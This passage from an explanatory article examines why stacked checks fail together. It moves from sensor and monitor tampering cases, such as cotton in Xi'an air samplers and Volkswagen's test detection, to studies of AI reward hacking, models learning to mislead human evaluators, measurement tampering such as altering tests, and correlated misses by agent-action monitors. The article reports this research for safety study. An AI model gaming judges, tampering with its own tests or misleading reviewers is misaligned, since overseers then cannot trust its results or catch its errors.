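| Exactly two sensors wrong | 12 | 114 |
| All three sensors wrong | 2 | 4 |
| Majority wrong | 14 | 118 |

When the sensors report numbers, two faulty ones may give different wrong values. If one reads too high and the other too low, the middle value is still correct. A common cause makes matching errors more likely. The A321's vanes froze about a minute apart, probably while the aircraft was flying at about the same angle, so they stuck in similar positions.

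A system can instead treat any disagreement as a warning. In the right-hand column, the sensors disagree for 174 hours, and a wrong reading goes unnoticed only during the 4 hours when all three are wrong. But a person or an automatic system has to respond to every warning, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-flight. The A321 could fall back on a simpler control mode with fewer automatic protections, which finally solved the crew's problem.

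### Two different devices at Buncefield

Two instruments of different designs are less likely to freeze or jam together, but the same people may neglect both. Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days. The Competent Authority, made up of the UK's safety and environmental regulators, explains the causes in *Buncefield*, published in 2011 after the criminal trials ended.

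The tank had a gauge that displayed the fuel level in the control room and triggered three alarms as the level rose. A separate switch should have sounded a fourth alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines if the fuel rose above these levels. The four alarms therefore relied on only two measurements. The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., which disabled its three alarms. The switch did not work either, and petrol began to spill at about 5:37. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time of the explosion, just after 6:00.

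The two devices failed for different technical reasons. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and nobody had established why. The switch had a lever for testing it, and a padlock should have held the lever in its working position afterwards. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and did not fit it. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in, or fall into, a position that disabled the switch after a routine test.

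The devices shared the same maintenance and management. The same contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, installed the switch and maintained the gauge. Supervisors often freed a stuck gauge themselves without recording the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. Outside auditors had examined the site, but they checked whether it had safety systems, not whether anyone used them or whether they worked.

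Faults in each device also made faults in the other more dangerous. The Competent Authority points out that the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because staff often left the switch disabled. Some supervisors knew that the gauges were unreliable, and one asked for a back-up switch.

A record from this tank alone might not show that the two devices' failures are related. If the switch never works, it fails equally often whether or not the gauge has stuck. Comparing well-run and badly run sites can show the dependence. Suppose each device fails 1% of the time at nine depots in ten and 30% of the time at the tenth, which is badly run, and the two fail independently at any one depot. Each device then fails 3.9% of the time overall. If their failures were also independent across all the depots taken together, both would fail 0.15% of the time.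 Instead, both fail 0.91% of the time, six times as often, and nearly always at the badly run depot.

A cloud of white vapour finally revealed the overflow. Tanker drivers and people outside the depot saw it and warned the staff, but the explosion came almost as soon as someone pressed the fire alarm.

The flow through the pipeline could have revealed the problem much earlier. The pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour before a late increase to 900. Even at the lower rate, about 1.4 million litres would have entered the tank between the gauge sticking and the first spill, almost a quarter of the tank's capacity, yet the display showed no change. The supervisors couldn't see the flow rate for that pipeline, and nobody told them about the increase.

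The gauging system could also compare the intended and measured movement of fuel and sound an alarm if they differed, according to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. This function was apparently not set up correctly for the tank that overflowed.

### Blocked air samplers in Xi'an

Someone who tampers with instruments can target a point that several checks share. In early 2016, officials in the Chang'an district of Xi'an, China, lowered the pollution readings at a national monitoring station by blocking its air samplers with cotton. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports 28 acts of tampering in February and early March.

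The station had safeguards against local interference. According to a case summary in the legal database InforMEA, the environment ministry had hired a company from another city to maintain it, and unauthorised people could not enter. But when the station moved to a new site that February, the head of the district's monitoring unit obtained its key and memorised the password to its monitors. Two employees later deleted surveillance footage on the official's instructions. The same group got past the lock, the password and the cameras, which would have counted as three safeguards.

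The cotton filtered out particles as a smog mask would, so it distorted the readings for both fine and coarse particles. A second instrument drawing air through the same cotton would have agreed with the first. Comparing the station's readings with official publications would not have revealed the distortion either, because the published figures came from the same samplers. The station sent its data every hour to the China Environmental Monitoring Centre, which published them live, and the ministry used them to rank 74 cities.

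The national centre noticed unusually low figures during a routine audit on 5 March 2016. The court then relied on a comparison with nearby stations, which had separate samplers. The table shows their readings for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across).

| Period in March 2016 | Chang'an station | Average of nearby stations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. | fell from 361 to 213 | rose from 316 to 361 |
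| 6 March, 4 p.m. to 5 p.m. | rose from 188 to 426 | fell from 318 to 310 |
| 6 March, 5 p.m. to 7 p.m. | fell from 426 to 309 | fell from 310 to 304 |

A real change in the city's air would probably have affected the neighbouring stations too. By the end of the last period, the Chang'an station matched them again.

In June 2017, the Xi'an Intermediate People's Court convicted five people of disrupting a computer information system. It held that the samplers were an integral part of that system, so blocking their airflow was enough to commit the offence. The head of the monitoring unit received 22 months in prison and the director of the district's environmental bureau 19 months, according to InforMEA. The other three received 15 or 16 months. The director argued that he had only gone along with the tampering, but the court found that he had known about it and asked for lower readings. None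 of the five appealed.

Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) gives the director's sentence as 17 months and attributes the tampering to officials' performance reviews, which depended closely on pollution readings. The same court convicted two officials from Yanliang, another Xi'an district, of similar tampering. At one point, the Yanliang station showed about 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, while other sites in the district showed more than four times as much.

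Stations in different districts can therefore give wrong readings for the same reason, even if no official has access to more than one of them. Comparing neighbouring stations works as long as most of them are sound. If officials had blocked the samplers at most stations, a working station would have looked faulty, as the working sensor did on the A321.

An accurate instrument can mislead when the air around it is not typical of the area. Caixin cites local reports that officials in Hanzhong, another city in the province, sprayed water near monitoring stations to reduce the dust. Accurate instruments at those stations would all have recorded cleaner air, however many there were, and only measurements elsewhere could have shown that the air in the rest of the city was no cleaner.

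### A suspicious temperature in Paris

In April 2026, gamblers made money from two sudden jumps in the temperature at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, used a single sensor there to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. The sensor belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service.

Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the recorded temperature jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on 15 April. On the second evening, it had fallen from an afternoon high of 18.8°C to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. People had bet about $1.4 million on the two days' temperatures. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), one trader made a profit of $21,398 from a $119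 bet on the second day. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size.

Evidence suggests that the air temperature did not jump across the wider area. Bubblemaps, a data analysis firm, found that no other weather station in the area recorded the spike that NPR describes. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who monitors the airport station for insurance contracts, noticed that humidity there fell abruptly at about the same time. Warming air from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by roughly a quarter, so the fall is consistent with warm air reaching the instruments, but it doesn't show where that air came from.

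Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, alerted Météo-France to both jumps. The weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging tampering with an automated data-processing system. It told DL News that it had based the complaint on physical findings on one of its instruments as well as on the data. Physical findings would be stronger evidence of tampering than an odd reading, but a spokesperson declined to give Insurance Journal further details.

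As of late April 2026, the police were still investigating and had not publicly confirmed a cause. Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, calls the popular story that someone warmed the sensor with a hair dryer an unverified rumour. The winning bets show that people had a motive to tamper, but not that any particular trader did so.

The bets depended on one sensor, whatever caused the jumps in its readings. Checking its reading on several websites would not have helped if they all took their data from that sensor. The other stations could expose the anomaly, but the betting rules did not use their readings to decide the result. Polymarket then let the earlier results stand and replaced the suspect sensor with one at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, so later bets still depended on a single sensor.

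Hallali warned that pilots and air traffic controllers also use the station's data for take-offs and landings, so tampering with it for a small bet could create a danger the gambler never intended.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests without anyone interfering with the laboratories' instruments. In the American tests, a car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised these conditions and switched the pollution controls to full strength. On the road, the software weakened the controls, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

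The laboratories shared a point of failure, the test procedure. Their instruments measured the exhaust correctly, but the exhaust was cleaner during the test than in normal driving. A second laboratory with better instruments would have found the same low emissions if it had followed the same procedure.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and measured their emissions on ordinary roads, mostly in California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty equipment probably did not explain the Volkswagens' results.

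High emissions on the road did not alone prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but California regulators kept testing and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to defeat the tests, and later said about 11 million cars worldwide were affected.

The road test worked because the software did not detect that it was a test. If regulators always drove the same route in the same way, a manufacturer could program its cars to detect that too. The problem is even harder with AI systems that can affect their own measurements.

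## Does optimising against several checks make them fail together?

It can, if the checks share a weakness. Suppose the water company's stack approves only 0.5% of bad reports, and its AI system rewrites a bad report until some version passes. If each version has the same independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one of *n* versions gets through is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

The chance that at least one version succeeds is about 5% for 10 versions, 63% for 200 and 99% for 1,000. Versions of one report usually resemble one another, so repeated attempts may succeed less often than this. A process that learns from each rejection may succeed sooner.

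Selection also changes which bad reports pass the checks. In the earlier example, each of three checks misses 10% of bad reports, and a common cause defeats all three in 2% of them. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one bad report has passed all three checks is 98%, compared with 18% if their errors were independent. About 97% of the bad reports that pass have the common cause, although only 2% of all bad reports do.

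Training can make that rare case common. If the company trains its writing model on approved reports, the model will write more reports like them, including the bad ones that passed. If the common cause comes to affect half of all bad reports, the joint miss rate rises from 2.05% to 50%, and the phi coefficient between any two checks rises from 0.18 to 0.85, even though the checks haven't changed. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever passes every check.

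### Training against one judge

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The scorer may be a model judge or a *reward model* trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Reward hacking* means getting a higher score by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of giving better answers.

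Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, using a single judge's approval as the reward. The judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table shows how one half-billion-parameter model did on new problems before and after training against each of three judges from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Size of judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
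|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the same model ended at 32% accuracy. The short training may explain why the model did not improve, but not why its accuracy fell to 9% with the weakest judge. A slightly larger model gained about five points when Wang rewarded correct answers.

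The largest judge was the most robust, but its miss rate on this model's wrong answers still rose from 16% to 47%. It also accepted a wrong solution from the slightly larger model that was correct until the last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they will not all make the same error. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the final layer's starting values and the order of the training examples. A much larger reward model stood in for human preferences and supplied the training labels. In some runs, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people.

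They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest score is closest to a stack of checks, because one low score is enough to give an answer a low combined score.

Coste and colleagues first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. With the two cautious rules, choosing from more answers never made the chosen answer worse, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Averaging did not prevent this decline when the labels were that noisy. Ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

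In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, and performance suffered.

These results probably overstate how well ensembles work. The larger reward model defined what counted as a good answer, so any bias it had, such as scoring long answers too highly, counted as correct. The experiment therefore could not detect a weakness that human raters introduce into every reward model.

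Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in later training.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about answers that one of them had picked as the best of many. Models with the same pretraining as the one that picked also overrated those answers, while models with different pretraining rated them significantly lower.

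Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately. In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat one from the original model 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, but it was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models being tested. A separate language model that was not trained on those preferences detected more reward hacking. An evaluator that shares training data with the reward models it checks can therefore miss the failure it is supposed to detect.

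Even the ensembles with separate pretraining had errors that every member shared:

- An assistant trained to be helpful gave about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all be wrong in the same way about cases unlike their training data. For example, preferred summaries in the human preference data were slightly longer than rejected ones, and the reward models all extended this pattern to summaries far longer than any that people had rated.

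*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three final layers performed about as well as three separate reward models while using less compute. This may be because ensembles mainly remove random errors from the last stage of training, so sharing everything before that stage loses little.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat each judge's score as a sum:

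score = true quality + error shared by all judges + judge's own error

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the effect of their individual errors but not of the errors they share. Disagreement between judges reflects only the individual errors. If every judge overrates long reports by the same amount, their scores are the same as they would be if long reports were better. The two cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone, so detecting the shared error requires an outside measure of quality.

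Selection makes the shared error matter more. Suppose a process picks the candidate with the highest average score out of *K*. If extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, and the judges are not biased on average, the score overstates the chosen candidate's quality by an expected amount of at most

√(2*v* ln *K*)

where *v* is the variance of the error in the average score. The table shows this limit when half of each judge's error variance is shared, in units of the standard deviation of one judge's error.

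| Candidates | One judge | Four judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.86 | 1.67 |
| 256 | 3.33 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

An unlimited number of judges choosing among 256 candidates has the same limit as one judge choosing among 16. If the judges shared no error, the limit for an unlimited number of them would be zero.

Afrin and Shihab ran a test with real judges, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Selecting by average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct candidate. Using five judges instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and no other way of combining their scores was clearly better than averaging. The answers came from a very weak model, so the figures may differ for a better one.

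Afrin and Shihab also cite work by Landesberg on using a judge to choose the best of four chatbot answers. The judge's overall correlation with the reference labels greatly overstated how much it helped, because the correlation mostly reflected differences between prompts, while choosing the best answer depends on telling apart answers to the same prompt.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for training. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, training against an ensemble of them approaches training against the true goal as the ensemble grows, but reward hacking persists if the models share an error.

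Judges from different model families can still fail together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics by having it judge its own answers. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with known answers. With much longer training, its accuracy collapsed while the score it gave itself kept rising. The same happened when three fixed models from other families judged alongside it. The answers had become full of stock claims that they were correct, and most of the judges approved them.

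A few correct answers helped more than the extra judges. Rentschler and Roberts showed the model that judged itself the correct answer to a fraction of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of problems and fell only slightly at 1%. They did not report combining correct answers with the four judges.

Some developers instead discard training examples on which judges disagree. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests this kind of filter and warns that it could remove cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss. In those cases, a stack of checks would catch the problem only because of that one judge.

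### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

Training against one check can also weaken another that was not used in training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models against automatic stand-ins for human judgement and then asked people to evaluate the results.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The reward came from either a reward model built for this task or a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests. The reward depended on simple tests because people in a pilot study had mostly used them.

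Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to evaluate each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They did not know whether an output was produced before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
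| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Carelessness by the evaluators is an unlikely explanation, since they spent at least as much time on the outputs after training, and the programmers wrote slightly more tests. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often.

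Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and reran part of its experiment. The software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward a persuasive argument but had no way to check it.

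Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They also tested the newer model with the passages cut short again and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return, so the original result depends on more than the missing text.

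They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with people. They accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, because human evaluators often lack time to read the source.

The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers after this training, but not that well-designed training would have the same effect. If none of the checks used in training can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training will improve whatever the checks measure, and a later human reviewer may rely on the same things.

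### What sways both people and models

Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering to their views. Reward models and model judges have some of the same weaknesses.

| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Approve flawed answers that are long | Reward models favoured ever longer summaries (Eisenstein and colleagues) |
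| Confidence | Approve flawed answers that are assertive | Judges approved stock assertions of correctness (Rentschler and Roberts) |
| Polish | Found consistent arguments for wrong answers more convincing (Wen and colleagues) | A judge accepted a fluent solution with a wrong final sum (Wang) |

This overlap is not surprising, since reward models learn from human preferences. Not every such preference is a mistake, because a longer or clearer answer is often better. Problems arise when optimisation pushes a feature far beyond the range in which it correlated with quality. Few of these studies both varied one feature at a time and showed the same answers to people and models, so it is hard to say how much each feature contributes to joint failures.

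An optimisation process can find a judge's preference for certain wording without any hint. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic process for improving AI agents raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by matching wording that the judge favoured, with no real improvement. Six rounds of refining the instructions for a judge of code quality did not solve the problem.

A judge's preference does less harm if the model rarely produces the feature the judge favours. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training models with judges that favoured certain wording, self-praise, formats or tones. Reward hacking did not appear in two settings, probably because the models showed the favoured behaviour too rarely for training to reinforce it much. Where it did appear, the models got worse at the task they had trained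 on, but some barely declined on general tests such as Arena-Hard, so a company that looked only at a general test could miss the damage.

### Measurement tampering

An AI system that acts in the world may be able to change the measurements themselves. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines *measurement tampering* as manipulating several measurements so that they indicate a good result that has not happened. Officials in Xi'an did this by blocking air-quality sensors with cotton. A programming agent could do it by altering the tests its code is supposed to pass.

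Several measurements do not rule this out, but they may help expose it, because a failed attempt can leave them contradicting one another. Roger and colleagues built four datasets to test whether a detector could learn from such contradictions.

| Collection | Desired outcome | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A simulated diamond is still in the vault after some code has run | Shine, hardness and a printed description of the contents |
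| Generated stories | An AI in a story really earns its target profit | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records |
| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three features of a rewritten version |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | Test results |

Each collection has a set of simple examples in which the measurements are always right, and a larger set in which all the measurements are sometimes positive even though the outcome did not occur. The detector has no labels showing which positive results in the larger set are false. Roger and colleagues scored it by how often it ranked a real success above a false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

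Their detectors mostly read a language model's internal activations after the model had learned to predict the measurements. One detector learned to recognise examples in which the measurements disagreed, on the theory that successful tampering would look similar inside the model. Afrin and Shihab point out that agreement on one case can't reveal a shared error, but a detector may still learn what tampering looks like from other cases where the measurements disagree.

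This detector did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect. It also beat simple methods on the text properties. On the diamond collection, four techniques clearly beat the simple methods, but Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close these techniques came to matching a detector trained on the true outcomes. No technique did significantly better than the simple methods on the programs, the most realistic of the four collections. Detection may have been harder on the programs and the text properties because they contained no strong traces of failed tampering.

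Roger and colleagues wrote the examples in advance, so no system was learning to avoid the detectors. They recommend testing that case next, because a detector used in training becomes another check the system can optimise against.

Wen and colleagues later tried a similar method on their own models. Earlier researchers had used it to detect deliberately planted flaws in programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on incorrect programs that resulted from training. A model may not internally represent that its program is wrong, in which case a detector would find no sign of the error in its activations.

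## Do checks of different kinds fail together less often?

Fixed rules and language models seem to miss different dangerous cases, at least when nobody is trying to evade the checks. Two language models often miss the same ones. The best evidence comes from Yang's study of checks on AI agents. But a second check helps only if it can catch what the first one misses, and a check that works differently may still miss the same cases.

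### Rules and model judges on the same actions

Yang tested five checks on 1,119 written examples of actions an AI agent might take, such as deleting a database. Of these, 560 were labelled dangerous enough to block, 379 safe and 180 deserving only a warning. The miss rates below refer to the 560 dangerous actions.

One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that each looked for a pattern in the action's text. The other four were model judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each check could allow an action, give a warning, block it or refer it to a person. The judges did not see the human-written description of each action, because many descriptions gave away the answer.

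The table compares two pairs of checks, with a referral to a person counted as a catch.

| | Missed alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Haiku was slightly more accurate than the rules, but Haiku and Opus together let through four times as many dangerous actions as the rules and Opus together. The same pattern appears across all the pairs, whether a referral counts as a catch or a miss. Measured in multiplication-equivalent layers, two independent checks would score 2.

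| | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Layers, rules and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Median phi, two judges | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Median phi, rules and one judge | 0.00 | 0.01 |

When referrals were counted as misses, the lowest possible scores were 1.02 to 1.17 for two judges and 1.01 to 1.09 for the rules and a judge. Pairs of judges were therefore much closer to complete overlap than to independence.

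Pairing judges from different vendors helped less than pairing a judge with a different kind of check. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions. It gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers when paired with each of the other judges and 1.83 when paired with the rules, again counting referrals as misses.

Yang also repeated the main test with fixed versions of the Claude models. Individual results changed a good deal. An older version of Sonnet missed 21 dangerous actions, while the newer one missed 95, but the older version raised false alarms on 76 safe actions, compared with 4. Pairing two judges still gave fewer layers (1.20 to 1.37) than pairing the rules with a judge (1.88 to 2.18).

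### Does a referral count as a catch?

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the dangerous actions to a person, while the rules referred 3 and the other judges between 2 and 17. Yang had no human reviewers, so it is unknown how many of those actions a person would have stopped. Five of the study's conclusions depended on how Yang counted the referred actions.

| | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
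|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its phi with each Claude judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Actions it caught that all three Claude judges missed | 21 | 13 |
| Layers, GPT-5.5 and one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which the rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, although some conclusions only became weaker. In each case, counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look better.

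Whether referrals count as misses or catches can also change which stack looks safest. If they count as misses, the four judges together missed 19 dangerous actions, while the rules paired with a single judge missed 7 to 14. If they count as catches, the four judges missed 5, and only one of the four pairings of the rules with a judge missed fewer.

Neither way of counting is right for a reviewer who catches some referred cases and misses others. If she misses a share *r* of the actions that GPT-5.5 refers to her, then

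real miss rate = 1.4% + 8.4% × *r*

At the water company, an engineer who misses 20% of referred cases would bring the judge's miss rate to about 3.1%. She might miss more of these cases than she usually does, since a judge probably refers the cases it finds hard. A company can measure *r* by including known bad cases among the referrals. Until then, it should report both figures.

### Catching what the other checks miss

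A check's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack of checks. If referrals count as misses, all three Claude judges missed the same 32 dangerous actions. The table shows how many of those 32 actions each of four other checks caught.

| Check added to the three judges | Missed alone | Caught of the 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 13 |
| Rules | 13.9% | 28 |
| Rules with an extra set for cloud services | 11.1% | 28 |
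| Blocklist of 50 text patterns | 85.7% | 2 |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the four on its own, but it caught fewer than half as many of these actions as the rules did. The extra cloud rules lowered the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but added nothing to the stack, because the judges already caught almost everything the new rules did. This was only one set of rules, so others might add more. The blocklist works much like the rules, but it recognised too few dangerous actions to help much.

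Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the share of the more accurate check's misses that the other check catches:

share caught = 1 − joint miss rate / smaller miss rate

With referrals counted as catches, the rules caught 88% of the actions that Opus missed, and Haiku caught 51%. If two checks are independent, the second catches the same share of the first's misses as it does of all bad cases, so an independent check that catches few bad cases adds little.

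A check that stopped 5% of all cases at random would make errors independent of the other checks' errors, but it would catch only 5% of the bad cases they missed. It would also stop 5% of good cases.

Some real checks are not much better than that. *Static analysers* look for known weaknesses in code without running it, so they work differently from a model judge. In one test in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 62% and 87% of the working programs that a language model wrote failed at least one security test, but the analysers flagged only about 5% of them. The flags identified insecure code barely better than chance. The study used the analysers to guide the model that wrote the code, but analysers this weak would probably also add little as a second check behind a judge.

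How well a check works also depends on the kind of case. The rules in Yang's study missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the three collections, but 52.9% in the third, which covered cloud accounts, databases and other areas the rules were not written for. Suppose a judge misses 10.5% of dangerous actions and an independent rule layer misses 52.9%. Together they would miss about 5.6%, slightly more than the 5.2% that Haiku and Opus missed together despite their correlated errors.

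On the third collection, the rules and a judge together missed at most 7 of the 87 dangerous actions, because the judges caught most of what the rules missed. But adding the rules to a judge no longer had an advantage over adding a second judge. On the second collection, with referrals counted as misses, the rules and a judge had done significantly better than two judges in all 12 comparisons, but on the third, only one of the 12 favoured the rules.

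### How far the result reaches

Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges are independent. The planned test required that a miss by one check change the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two in either direction, and no pair passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, with referrals counted as catches, the data were consistent with a miss by one check cutting the odds of a miss by the other to about a third, raising them tenfold, or anything in between. All four pairs passed a looser test, which required phi below 0.30, but Yang rejected that test because two judges whose errors were clearly correlated also passed it.

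The rules paired with a judge scored clearly higher than two judges only when all three collections were combined. They also scored higher in each collection alone, but nearly all the confidence intervals overlapped. The same project produced the rules and the collections, and it had used one collection to tune the rules and another to find gaps in them.

A test on another team's data gave a weaker result. With referrals counted as misses, the rules missed 77% of 558 risky pieces of code, and the three Claude judges missed between 60% and 73%. Yang placed each pair on a scale from 0 (the greatest possible overlap) to 1 (independence).

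| | Original actions | Another team's code |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 0.86 to 1.10 | 0.43 to 0.49 |
| Two judges | 0.08 to 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The rules' failures still overlapped less with a judge's than another judge's did, but they were no longer close to independent. Much of the remaining overlap came from code that was hard for every check. When most checks fail on most cases, using a different kind of check gives less protection.

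Yang also tried to measure how much of the correlation between judges came from difficulty. For each pair, Yang measured an action's difficulty as the share of the other checks that missed it. The table shows how much of each pair's excess joint misses this measure explained.

| Checks used to measure difficulty | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
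| The other two judges and the rules | 31.8% | 48.1% |

The estimate falls when the rules are included because the cases they miss are a poor guide to which cases judges find hard. In the higher estimates, a flaw shared by all four judges would be counted as difficulty, because the other two would also miss the cases it affects. So none of these figures can show how much a company would gain by making cases easier to judge.

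Other evidence suggests that checks using different methods can still fail together. Yang cites a study by Alotaibi and colleagues of seven defences for one language model, including text filters, a safety classifier and detectors that read the model's internal activity. Failures were correlated in all 15 pairs they could measure, with phi between 0.30 and 0.75. An adversary was adapting to the defences, and every defence depended on the same model. Either could explain why the results differ from Yang's. Yang's figures may not hold when there is an adversary.

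Checks of different kinds can also share false alarms. The rules and the DeepSeek judge each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 safe actions. Both flagged the same 6 actions, compared with about 1 expected by chance. The other judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules, so the overlap may be specific to DeepSeek.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Replacing two models' written answers with *probes*, classifiers that read the models' internal activations, does not make the two checks more independent. Gorbett and colleagues compared the two methods after adjusting the thresholds so that both accepted the same number of claims. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their written answers and 9.1% when judged by their probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, as their errors were slightly more correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25.

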